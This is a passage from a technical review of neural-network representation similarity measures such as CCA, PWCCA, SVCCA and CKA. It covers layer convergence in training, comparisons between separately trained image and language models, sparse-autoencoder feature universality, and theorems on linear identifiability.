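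In one study, researchers trained six-layer transformers with three different objectives: translating a sentence, predicting the next word, and *masked language modelling*, in which the network recovers tokens that have been hidden or replaced. The data, architecture and starting weights were the same for all three. As measured by PWCCA, changing the objective altered the representations far more than changing the random starting weights did. The translation and masked models were more similar to each other than to the next-word model, perhaps because both can use the whole sentence, while the next-word model can use only the words so far.

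The objectives also affected how much the representation changed at each layer. In the translation model, the PWCCA distance between neighbouring layers shrank steadily from bottom to top, so each layer changed the representation less than the one before. In the other two models, the distance did not shrink steadily.

PWCCA measures how much a representation changes, but not which information it gains or loses, so Voita and colleagues also sorted the representations into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much each cluster revealed about the input token. The next-word model gradually lost information about the input token as it built up information about the next one. The masked model lost some information about the token's identity in the lower layers, while taking in context, and recovered it in the top two layers. The translation model lost much less information about the input token.

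Voita and colleagues also used PWCCA to measure the influence of individual tokens. They prevented the other tokens in a sentence from drawing on a chosen token at one layer, then measured how much the other tokens' representations changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than common ones, especially in the first layer of the translation model and in all layers of the next-word model. When they retrained these two models with a tenth of the input tokens randomly replaced, the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. This supports their earlier suspicion that the models were relying too heavily on rare tokens.

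### Transformers and large language models

The closest recent counterpart to the original measurement is in *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024). The researchers studied five models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. At each checkpoint, they used linear CKA to compare each layer's activations with its activations at the final training step, step 143,000.

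Earlier layers converged faster in models of every size. Larger models also converged faster overall, because more of their later layers settled early. A fifth of the way through training, the largest model's average similarity to its final state was 0.8 for the feed-forward components and 0.7 for the attention components, compared with around 0.5 in the two smallest models. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the larger models as stable by this point, although an average of 0.7 or 0.8 still allows considerable further change.

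Diehl Martinez and colleagues chose activations that avoid one of the problems with the residual network. A transformer also has shortcuts, and each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. The researchers compared only what each component adds to this total, so a later layer can't look settled merely because it carries a copy of earlier layers' output.

Another way to check the order is to look at the weights instead of the activations, as *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) did for a three-layer transformer that learned to predict the output of random-number generators. The embedding layer, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, reached a usable state first, and the deeper layers then began to change more quickly. When the model started from weights trained on a simpler version of the task, the embedding layer was ready almost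 immediately, and the deeper layers could adapt straight away. This suggests that layers learn from the bottom up because the deeper ones can't make much progress until they have useful input.

*Learning Less Is More* (2026) reports that in GPT-style language models, attention in the upper layers can become sharply focused before the lower layers have developed stable features, which makes the model worse. Slowing the learning of the weights that control upper-layer attention delayed this focusing without delaying the lower layers. Layers therefore do not always develop from the bottom up.

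The clearest exception comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them like words. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) compared each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs, rather than only with its final state. Sharon and Dar trained networks for up to 4,000 epochs, long after the networks had fitted their training data perfectly. The layers of the vision transformer changed in step with one another, while those of a residual network did not. Sharon and Dar attribute this to the strong effect of shortcuts in vision transformers, but residual networks have shortcuts too, so shortcuts alone can't explain the difference.

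The layers of language models also show some synchrony during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how evenly variance is spread across the directions of a layer's representation space and found the same three phases at every depth. This is compatible with bottom-up convergence, because layers can enter a phase together and still reach their final representations at different times.

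The bottom-up order holds for the Pythia models that Diehl Martinez and colleagues studied, but not for every transformer. The largest Pythia model they studied has 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and the researchers say it's unclear whether their findings extend to other models and datasets.

### Does an early plateau mean that a layer has finished learning?

A layer may still have something to learn when its curve is flat and near 1.

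One is that each layer's activations depend on all the layers below it. In a simple network without shortcuts, the activations of layer $i$ are

$$X_i(t) = f\bigl(X_{i-1}(t),\, w_i(t)\bigr),$$

where $w_i(t)$ stands for the layer's own weights. Suppose that a layer's weights had their final values from the very first step. Its activations would still differ from their final state for as long as the layer below kept changing. The measurement would therefore show this layer converging late, even though it had learned nothing during training. An upper layer can appear to settle first only if it is insensitive to the changes below or compensates for them, as the top layers probably do. Some degree of bottom-up order is thus built into any comparison of activations, including CKA and the comparison of what each component adds. The weight-based measurement doesn't have this problem, but it covers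 only one small transformer.

Before training begins, some layers are already more similar to their final state than others. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks in the PWCCA paper has 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels of a colour image, so each filter receives 27 numbers. Before the nonlinear function is applied, all 64 outputs are weighted sums of the same 27 numbers, and almost any random weights will make them span all 27 dimensions. An untrained layer and a trained one then span the same subspace, so plain CCA gives them a similarity of exactly 1. The nonlinear function lowers this score, but the first layer still has a head start that does not come from learning.

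Other similarity scores can be high without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models with one another and found an average CKA of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. Within a single vision transformer, *TGO-II* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) found that both SVCCA and CKA between layers fell early in training and then levelled off. These results compare models or layers with one another rather than a layer with its own final state.

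A simple correction is to measure how much of the initial gap a layer has closed:

$$\text{progress}(t) = \frac{s_{ii}(t) - s_{ii}(0)}{1 - s_{ii}(0)}.$$

Suppose that halfway through training, one layer's similarity to its final state has risen from 0.80 to 0.90, and another's from 0.20 to 0.60. Both have closed half the gap to 1, although the first looks much closer to finished. Plots of the raw score should at least include the untrained network, so that readers can see how far each layer has come.

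The plain mean also depends on how many directions a layer has. If ten of a layer's directions are in their final form and the rest correlate with the final state at only 0.3, mean CCA is 0.65 for a layer with 20 directions and 0.34 for one with 200. Image classifiers often become wider towards the output. The networks in the PWCCA paper go from 64 filters to 512, so this effect alone could make their upper layers seem to converge later. Width also changes how high the scores rise by chance.

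Whether a layer appears to have finished learning depends on how the measure weights strong and faint neurons. The two layers of the running example can represent the same layer at a checkpoint and at the end of training. At the checkpoint, the strong neuron is already in its final form, but the faint one is still changing. SVCCA and linear CKA score the pair at or very near 1, as if the layer had finished learning, but mean CCA gives 0.80 because of the change in the faint neuron. That change could matter to the network's output if the next layer relies on the faint neuron.

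A layer can stop changing without having reached a good state. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* suggests that shallower layers learn faster because the loss varies more gently around their solutions, which makes their gradients (which determine how each weight changes) more stable. But *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that it's unclear whether shallow layers stop because they have reached their best state or because useful gradients no longer reach them. In the Pythia models and many others, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also declines towards the end of training, and this slows every layer whether or not it has more to learn.

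The final state also may not be the best one to compare with. When Sharon and Dar trained a residual network with Adam, a widely used optimiser, its first layer ended up more similar to its random starting state than to its state at the epochs with the best performance on new images. They did not see this with plain gradient descent or in vision transformers. On a curve of similarity to the final state, a layer like this one would appear far from trained after its useful early learning, and its later drift away from that learning would appear as progress.

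## What the methods found about separately trained networks

The neurons of two separately trained networks do not correspond, so CCA is more useful here than within a single training run. Researchers have used it to compare networks that differ in their random starting weights, labels, width, learning rate or architecture. More recently, they have applied SVCCA to the features of language models.

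### Different random starts and architectures

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from two random starts and compared the results. The two trained networks were similar in their first and last layers and less similar in their middle layers. Li and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they matched neurons between networks.

One would expect the layers near the input and output to agree, since both networks receive the same pixels and have to produce the same ten class scores. The middle layers, which matched only partly in this experiment, are freer to vary, so they are a better test of whether two networks end up with the same representation.

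A convolutional network and a residual network, both trained on CIFAR-10, were also most similar in their lower layers. Their similarity kept falling towards the top and did not rise again at the end, probably because the comparison covered only convolutional layers and so left out the class scores.

Each result comes from a single pair of networks, with no untrained pair for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the similarity came from training. Kornblith and colleagues later showed that CCA-based scores often fail to identify corresponding layers in separately trained networks, which casts doubt on such comparisons.

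### Correct labels and shuffled labels

A large network can learn to give the listed label for every image in a training set even when the labels have been shuffled. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network has to memorise them, and it fails on new images. Morcos and colleagues investigated whether such networks also differ internally from networks that generalise.

Researchers trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with shuffled labels, until each fitted its training data almost perfectly. All five memorising networks had the same shuffled labels. The researchers averaged each channel over all positions in the image, then used PWCCA on the training images to compare every pair of networks layer by layer. There were 10 pairs within each group and 25 between the groups.

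In the early layers, all pairs were about equally similar, which suggests that networks need similar edge detectors whatever the labels. In later layers, the generalising networks were more similar to one another than the memorising ones were, though still far from identical. Two memorising networks were no more alike than a memorising network and a generalising one, even though the two memorising networks had learned the same answers.

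At the output, the networks within each group agreed almost perfectly on the training images, as their training required. On new images, only the generalising networks still agreed. Morcos and colleagues conclude that each memorising network memorised the training images in a different way.

Training on correct labels could also make networks' representations similar even if the networks work differently. A network that generalises tends to group images of the same class together in its later layers. Because every network learns the same ten classes, two such networks will share the directions that separate them, even if they recognise the classes from different cues. Networks trained on shuffled labels have no natural grouping to share until near the output. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a similarity in how the networks compute.

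Mean CCA and SVCCA gave the same broad pattern as PWCCA, though both gave larger distances for the early layers. Mean CCA also did not show the generalising networks becoming more similar again over the last two layers. Cosine and Euclidean distance showed no difference between the groups, which is unsurprising because they compare each neuron only with the neuron at the same index in the other network.

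### Width and test accuracy

Morcos and colleagues next varied the width of the network. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer by one of 13 factors between 0.25 and 7, and trained five networks at each width. The final convolutional layer had 128 filters in the narrowest networks and 3,584 in the widest. Wider networks were more alike, and the effect was much weaker before training:

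| Networks | Similarity, narrowest | Similarity, widest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 0.33 | about 0.37 |
| Trained | about 0.53 | about 0.72 |

The researchers had expected this result from the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which holds that large networks train well because they are more likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights, meaning weights that happen to train well. If so, two large networks might be more likely to contain the same lucky subnetwork. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, since the researchers did not look for the subnetworks.

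Comparing layers of different widths directly would have been misleading, partly because the similarity score that unrelated layers get by chance depends on their width. Morcos and colleagues therefore compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer of every network. They argue that this should make wide networks look less similar than they are, because the sample leaves out more of a wide layer.

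If the final layers of two wide networks spanned exactly the same 500 dimensions, and 128 filters sampled from each spanned a random part of that space, the mean squared CCA correlation between the two samples would average only 128/500, or 0.26. Sampling therefore understates the similarity of wide networks, so the tendency of wider networks to learn more similar representations may be stronger than measured.

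Across pairs of networks, the correlation between CCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. The researchers suggest that one could therefore predict a network's accuracy on new data without setting any data aside, by training several copies and measuring how similar they are on the training images. Greater similarity would predict better accuracy.

This is a much stronger claim than the correlation supports. The networks differed in width, and wider networks were more alike and more accurate. Any quantity that rises steadily with width, such as the number of weights, would also correlate strongly with accuracy here. The 13 groups contain 130 pairs, but only 13 different widths. A better test would hold width constant, vary something else that affects accuracy, and check whether the more accurate networks are still more alike.

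### Two hundred networks in five clusters

In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues compared 200 networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 with different random starts and learning rates. They measured the CCA distance between the eighth layers of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, and one cluster was very different from the other four. All the networks had reached a similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy, so comparing loss or accuracy would not have shown most of these differences.

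An earlier study had found clusters in the same networks by *ablation*, which means deleting more and more filters and measuring how well each network still performed. The researchers plotted each network's robustness to ablation against its generalisation error and coloured the points by CCA cluster. The two sets of clusters matched almost perfectly.

The match between the CCA and ablation results is good evidence that CCA detected a real difference, because ablation measures changes in a network's output and does not compare activations. But the two methods are less independent than they seem. If the learning rate affects both a network's representation and its robustness to ablation, both methods will sort the networks by learning rate, even if neither property affects the other.

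Morcos and colleagues interpret the clusters as distinct kinds of solution, largely determined by the settings of the training algorithm. That may be right, but separate clusters would also appear if the representation changed smoothly with the learning rate and the researchers had tried only a few widely spaced rates. Testing rates in between would show which explanation is correct.

### Are the shared directions the useful ones?

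When Raghu and colleagues kept only the 25 directions on which two networks agreed most, accuracy hardly fell. Morcos and colleagues did not settle what makes such directions special. In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) used agreement between networks to choose which directions to keep.

They took four vision transformers of different sizes, all trained on ImageNet, and removed the final layer that assigns classes. Without it, each model turns an image into a list of 192 to 1,024 numbers, depending on the model. They ran CCA between the lists from two models and kept as many of the larger model's canonical variables as the smaller model had dimensions. They then trained a linear classifier on these variables, using a tenth of the ImageNet training images. The last column below comes from their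 other experiments, in which CCA kept all of the model's dimensions.

| Model (dimensions) | Partner | Dimensions kept | Accuracy, original | Principal components | CCA | CCA, all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (384) | Tiny | 192 | 63.3% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| Base (768) | Tiny | 192 | 68.6% | 65.8% | 69.9% | 74.7% |
| Base (768) | Small | 384 | 68.6% | 68.4% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
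| Large (1,024) | Tiny | 192 | 79.6% | 78.1% | 76.3% | 81.2% |
| Large (1,024) | Small | 384 | 79.6% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Large (1,024) | Base | 768 | 79.6% | 79.8% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

In four of the six cases, CCA performed better than both the original representation and the same number of principal components. Lewis and colleagues conclude that agreement between models identifies useful directions better than variance within one model does.

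However, CCA also whitens the representation, which can make a linear classifier easier to train. For the narrower of the two models, CCA only whitens and rotates the representation, so the classifier receives the same information as before. Yet the tiny model's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 44.7%, 44.8% and 44.8% with three different partners. Whitening is the more likely cause, because the choice of partner made almost no difference. Lewis and colleagues instead describe the gain as knowledge passing from the larger model to the smaller one.

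Keeping only the shared dimensions lowered accuracy in all six cases, compared with keeping every dimension after whitening. Some of the losses were small. The shared half of the base model's dimensions gave 73.1% accuracy, against 74.7% for all of them. That half therefore held most of what the classifier needed, but a different half might have done equally well. Testing this would require comparing the CCA directions with an equal number of whitened principal components.

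CCA also did worse on some other datasets. On Caltech-101, it lowered accuracy, while principal components raised it. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's very uneven class sizes.

### Recurrent networks with different activity and similar dynamics

Networks can also be similar in ways that a low CCA score doesn't show. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three simple tasks. The networks covered 96 combinations of architecture, activation function, number of neurons and penalty on large weights, each trained from 30 random starts. The four architectures included the LSTM, and the two activation functions were ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and tanh, which squashes values into the range −1 to 1.

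They compared the networks' activity with SVCCA, keeping about 95% of the variance, and drew maps that place similar networks close together. On all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. Linear CKA gave similar clusters.

The researchers then looked at how the networks solved the tasks. A *fixed point* of a recurrent network is a pattern of activity that stays the same as long as the input does. If the fixed point is stable, nearby activity moves towards it. In the first task, the network had to remember whether the last non-zero signal on each of three input channels was +1 or −1. A typical network stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points at the corners of a rough cube. Unstable fixed points between the corners steered the activity from one memory to another when an input changed.

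Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared these structures by drawing each network's fixed points as a graph. They nudged the activity away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it ended up, which gave the probability of moving from each point to every other. By this measure, networks of all four architectures had reached very similar solutions.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose two networks each store three bits, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, with values of +1 or −1, and spend equal time in all eight states. Each network has one neuron per bit. Network A also has neurons that compute $s_1s_2$ and $s_1s_3$, while network B has neurons that compute $s_2s_3$ and $s_1s_2s_3$. These seven patterns are uncorrelated over the eight states, so the canonical correlations are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and mean CCA is 0.6. All five neurons in each network have equal variance, so SVCCA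 also gives 0.6. Yet both networks hold the same eight memories, and each bit is available to the output from a single neuron.

The other two tasks gave broadly similar results. In the second, the networks had to produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on the input. Every network had one fixed point for each input frequency, with activity circling around it. The arrangement of these points did not vary systematically with architecture or activation function.

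In the third task, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. All the architectures kept the running total along a line of fixed points, but the arrangement of these points differed between activation functions. The simplest architecture kept the total in one direction of activity, while the others spread it over many.

The comparison also favours the fixed points to some extent. A graph of fixed points omits most of the detail that SVCCA measures, so it has fewer ways to differ between networks. For the first task, the researchers also excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These networks were less than 10% of the total.

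SVCCA correctly detected that the activity differed, but its score does not show whether the networks solve the task in the same way. On the third task, the average canonical correlation could be higher between a trained and an untrained network than between two trained networks with different activation functions. On the researchers' map, ReLU networks that had learned the task lay closer to untrained ReLU networks than to tanh networks that had also learned it.

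*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the more general point that a conclusion based on one similarity score depends on that score's criterion for treating two representations as the same.

### Comparing the features of language models

Recent studies have used SVCCA to investigate whether different language models represent the same concepts. Single neurons are hard to compare because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to break a layer's activations down into simpler parts, called *features*. It learns a large dictionary of features, often tens of thousands, and rebuilds the activations on each token from only a few of them:

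$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's list of activations on one token, $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ responds to that token, and $d_i$ is the feature's fixed direction in the layer's activation space.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the directions $d_i$ instead of the activations. Their matrices have one row per feature rather than one row per input. In the earlier studies, row 12 of both activation matrices came from the same input, but row 12 of each feature matrix is an arbitrary feature, so the rows of the two matrices don't correspond.

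CCA ignores the order of the columns but depends on the order of the rows. If one compares layer $X$ of the running example with a copy of itself in which the first two rows have changed places, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and mean CCA falls from 1 to 0.5. So Lan and colleagues first had to decide which features belong together:

1. They ran the same text through both models and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. This requires models that divide text into tokens in the same way.
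2. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose responses correlated with it best.
3. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and pairs in which several features shared one partner. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained.
4. They computed SVCCA between the directions of the remaining pairs, then repeated the calculation with the same features paired at random.

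A high SVCCA score suggests that a linear map relates the two models' activation spaces, at least for the features that remain. If the second model's activations were an exact linear function of the first model's, $y = xA$, where $A$ loses no information, then the same responses $f_i$ with the directions $d_iA$ would rebuild $y$ as well as the original features rebuild $x$. The two sets of directions would then have an SVCCA score close to 1.

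The highest scores came from middle layers. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models, scored 0.70 with each other, while random pairs scored 0.009. Gemma-1-2B and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 0.84 at layer 12, with about half the pairs kept. Two Llama models scored 0.3 at a late layer, with 7% of the pairs kept.

The researchers also tested groups of features that respond to related words. These figures compare layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B:

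| Concept | Pythia: pairs | SVCCA | Random pairing | Gemma: pairs | SVCCA | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

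All but one of these scores are well above what random pairing gives. The exception is countries in the Gemma models, where about 7% of random pairings scored as high. The scores for small groups depend heavily on how many directions the SVD step keeps, because with 24 pairs in spaces of 512 and 768 dimensions, plain CCA would return 1 for any pairing.

Random pairing keeps the same features and changes only which ones are matched, so the gap is good evidence that features with similar responses also have similarly arranged directions. It is not evidence that the models share most of their features, because the filters had already removed about 80% of the pairs. Lan and colleagues claim only *weak universality*, meaning that models learn related features with similar relations among them, but not entirely the same features.

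Even this similarity depends on the measure. The Gemma-2 models scored 0.70 when the researchers looked for the best linear map between their features, but 0.195 when they compared the distances between features in each model. Filtering the features also changes the score. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing features that shared a partner raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35.

As a control, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a Pythia model with random weights and compared them with SAEs from the real model. The scores were very low, which suggests that the similarity does not come from the text alone. However, only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters. This may be partly because they trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs. When SAEs from models with normal weights were trained as briefly, only 2% to 4% of the pairs passed.

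### Later work on language-model features

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, repeated the comparison of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 between layers 14 and 19. It was around 0.35 in the early layers and 0.37 in the larger model's last layer. Random pairs scored between 0.005 and 0.034.

Raghu and colleagues found nearly the reverse in image classifiers, where the middle layers agreed least. The two results don't contradict each other, because one comes from comparing responses to images and the other from comparing the directions of selected features. But together they don't support one general rule about which layers networks share.

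Son and colleagues also found that features can respond similarly without having similarly arranged directions. The average correlation between the responses of paired features was highest in some early and late layers, where SVCCA was low. Lan and colleagues report one case with an average correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03. This pattern may arise because many early features respond to a single token. Such a feature can easily respond to the same token in two models even if its directions in them are unrelated.

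Son and colleagues also combined two concepts at a time. Features for emotions and time scored 0.62, and those for nature and people 0.63, but those for countries and people scored 0.03, below the 0.13 for random pairs. Son and colleagues suggest that models rarely group countries with people during training. But the two high scores came from comparing layer 10 of both models, while the low score came from comparing layer 10 with layer 19, so the choice of layers could also explain the difference.

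All these comparisons depend on SAEs, which learn different features each time they are trained. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same Pythia model from different random starts, corresponding layers had an average SVCCA score of 0.376, compared with 0.70 for two different Gemma models. With a small one-layer model and longer training, the score was 0.94. A low score between two language models can therefore come from differences between the SAEs rather than between the models.

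When two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained from different random starts, a smaller share of their features match if their dictionaries are larger. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in the second SAE when each SAE had 512 features. The share fell to 87.0% with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768.

Comparing groups of features may avoid part of this problem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that change from one SAE to the next still lie within subspaces that stay much the same. The SAEs seem to divide the same subspace into different features, much as two layers can span one plane with different neurons. They also found that the stable features account for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions.

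Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used a method other than SVCCA to compare SAE features from transformers with those from Mamba, a different language-model architecture, and found that most were similar. This is some evidence that the similarity between models does not appear only when SVCCA is used.

*Features of SAEs are universal*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, describes a more direct test on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one copy failed on the others, and in most layers its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. After the researcher rotated the other copies' activations to match the first copy's as closely as possible, the SAE reproduced 85% to 99% of the variance.

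If a rotation is enough, the copies are more alike than a high CCA score would require, because CCA also allows stretching. But the same post reports that the SAE reproduced 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. So the rotation may have worked mainly by lining up the directions in which the two copies vary most. That would not require the copies to represent individual tokens in the same way.

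## What is lost by ignoring invertible linear maps

The rotation that aligned the copies of Pythia-70m preserved the scale of every direction, but CCA would also ignore a map that stretched some directions a hundredfold and shrank others. The main dispute about CCA is whether a similarity score should ignore such large differences.

### What the next layer can undo

The basic argument for ignoring an invertible map $A$ is that the next layer can cancel it by using the weights $A^{-1}W$ instead of $W$. Morcos and colleagues give this as a reason CCA suits neural networks.

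In the running example, suppose the neurons of $X$ change from $10e_1$ and $e_2$ to $e_1$ and $10e_2$. A neuron in the next layer with weights 3 and 2 computed $30e_1 + 2e_2$ before the change. With weights 30 and 0.2, it computes the same thing after the change.

In a ReLU network, this change can leave the output exactly the same. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times larger, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the effect. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even if different neurons have the largest activations in each.

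The argument is weaker for other maps. A ReLU layer can't produce negative activations, so it usually can't produce a rotated copy of its own output. Shortcut connections cause another difficulty, because several later layers may use the same activations and would all have to absorb the map.

In convolutional networks, the next layer can compensate for a map that mixes the channels in the same way at every position, but generally not for one that mixes positions. CCA on a flattened layer is unchanged by either kind of map. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that randomly shuffling the positions destroys an image's spatial structure but leaves CKA unchanged. Shuffling is an orthogonal map, so this objection applies equally to CKA and CCA.

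### Models with identical outputs

By the absorbed-weights argument, an invertible linear map need not change a network's output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a converse for the last representation before the output. Under certain conditions, if two models have the same output probabilities, an invertible linear map must relate their representations at that layer.

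Their theorem covers models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\bigl(f(x)^{\mathsf T} g(y)\bigr)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\bigl(f(x)^{\mathsf T} g(y')\bigr)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of $M$ activations for input $x$, and $g(y)$ is a list of $M$ output weights for label $y$. Many image classifiers have this form. So do GPT-2 and GPT-3, for which the labels are the possible next tokens, and BERT, which predicts hidden tokens.

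Suppose a second model, with $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$, gives the same probabilities. The proof has three steps.

1. The ratio of the probabilities of any two labels $a$ and $b$ is the same in both models. The denominators cancel in this ratio, so taking logarithms gives
$$\bigl(g(a) - g(b)\bigr)^{\mathsf T} f(x) = \bigl(\tilde g(a) - \tilde g(b)\bigr)^{\mathsf T} \tilde f(x).$$
2. Choose $M$ pairs of labels and make the differences in their output weights the columns of two square matrices, $L$ and $\tilde L$. The $M$ equations become $L^{\mathsf T} f(x) = \tilde L^{\mathsf T} \tilde f(x)$.
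3. If both matrices are invertible, then $\tilde f(x) = (\tilde L^{\mathsf T})^{-1} L^{\mathsf T} f(x)$.

The matrix in the last step is the same for every input. In this report's notation, the two activation matrices satisfy $Y = XA$ with $A = L\tilde L^{-1}$, so mean CCA between them is exactly 1. Their linear CKA can still be close to 0, because the proof doesn't limit how much $A$ stretches the activations.

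Step 3 requires that some choice of pairs makes both matrices invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the *diversity condition*. This needs at least $M + 1$ labels. With two labels and two activations, for example, the output depends on only one weighted sum of the activations, so the activations could vary freely in the other direction without changing the output.

Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions in its representation. Many image classifiers have too few classes to meet it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the theorem would cover a classifier trained on it only if the last hidden layer had at most nine neurons. One of the networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained has 64 neurons in that layer.

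Roeder and colleagues also compared trained models, whose outputs are never exactly equal. They trained a small language model with a two-dimensional representation from two random starts. The two sets of representations looked different, but a linear map fitted after training brought them close together. In their experiments, the linear match improved with more data, larger networks and further training.

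### Models with nearly identical outputs

The theorem requires the outputs to be exactly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have representations that are far from linearly related, however small the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their outputs. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

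The construction gives each label an output vector of length $\rho$ and places each input's representation closest to the vector for its own label. The second model rearranges the labels, so labels with neighbouring vectors in the first model may be far apart in the second. As $\rho$ grows, both models become almost certain of the same label for each input, and their outputs converge while their representations stay fixed.

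| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Mean CCA is near 0 throughout, even when the outputs are almost indistinguishable. The arrangement of the labels mainly affects the probabilities of the wrong labels. One model might rate a picture of a cat as slightly more likely to be a dog than a chair, and the other might do the reverse. If all these probabilities are tiny, they contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence or to the training loss. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different representations.

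Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in practice by training a residual network on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional final representation. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but mean CCA between them was only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between the cars and the ships in one network, and between the cars and the horses in the other. This is evidence that equally good networks can arrange their classes differently. But the two networks' outputs were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the table. Also, with ten classes in two dimensions, each class can have only a couple of neighbours, a restriction that wider layers avoid.

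Closeness under a stricter measure does limit how much two models' representations can differ. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on how much the differences between the two models' log-probabilities vary, so disagreements about very unlikely labels count too. If this distance is $\varepsilon$ and the representations have $M$ dimensions, the dissimilarity of suitably transformed representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale related to CCA. The bound is loose. With two dimensions, it is informative only for distances below 0.25, and the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. With 768 dimensions, the distance would have to be below 0.00065.

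*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a similar result for logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough, one model's representations are close to an invertible linear map of the other's. The paper also extends the bound to the KL divergence, presumably under conditions that exclude Nielsen and colleagues' construction.

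These theorems support treating linearly related representations as equivalent at the last layer, but they don't predict that separately trained networks will have high CCA scores. They also don't cover earlier layers, where Nielsen and colleagues describe the problem as open.

### Training depends on scale

Kornblith and colleagues argue against invariance to all invertible linear maps. They accept that the next layer can undo such a map, but point out that gradient descent trains the original and transformed networks differently.

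Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the next layer's weights $W$, so that one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes them to $W - \eta G$. In the equivalent network, with activations $XA$ and weights $A^{-1}W$, the gradient is $A^{\mathsf T}G$. After one step, that network computes what the original would compute with weights

$$W - \eta\, A A^{\mathsf T} G.$$

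The two networks stay equivalent for every gradient only if $A$ is orthogonal ($AA^{\mathsf T} = I$). For example, when the neurons of $X$ change from $10e_1$ and $e_2$ to $e_1$ and $10e_2$, the effective step becomes 100 times smaller for the first neuron's weight and 100 times larger for the second's.

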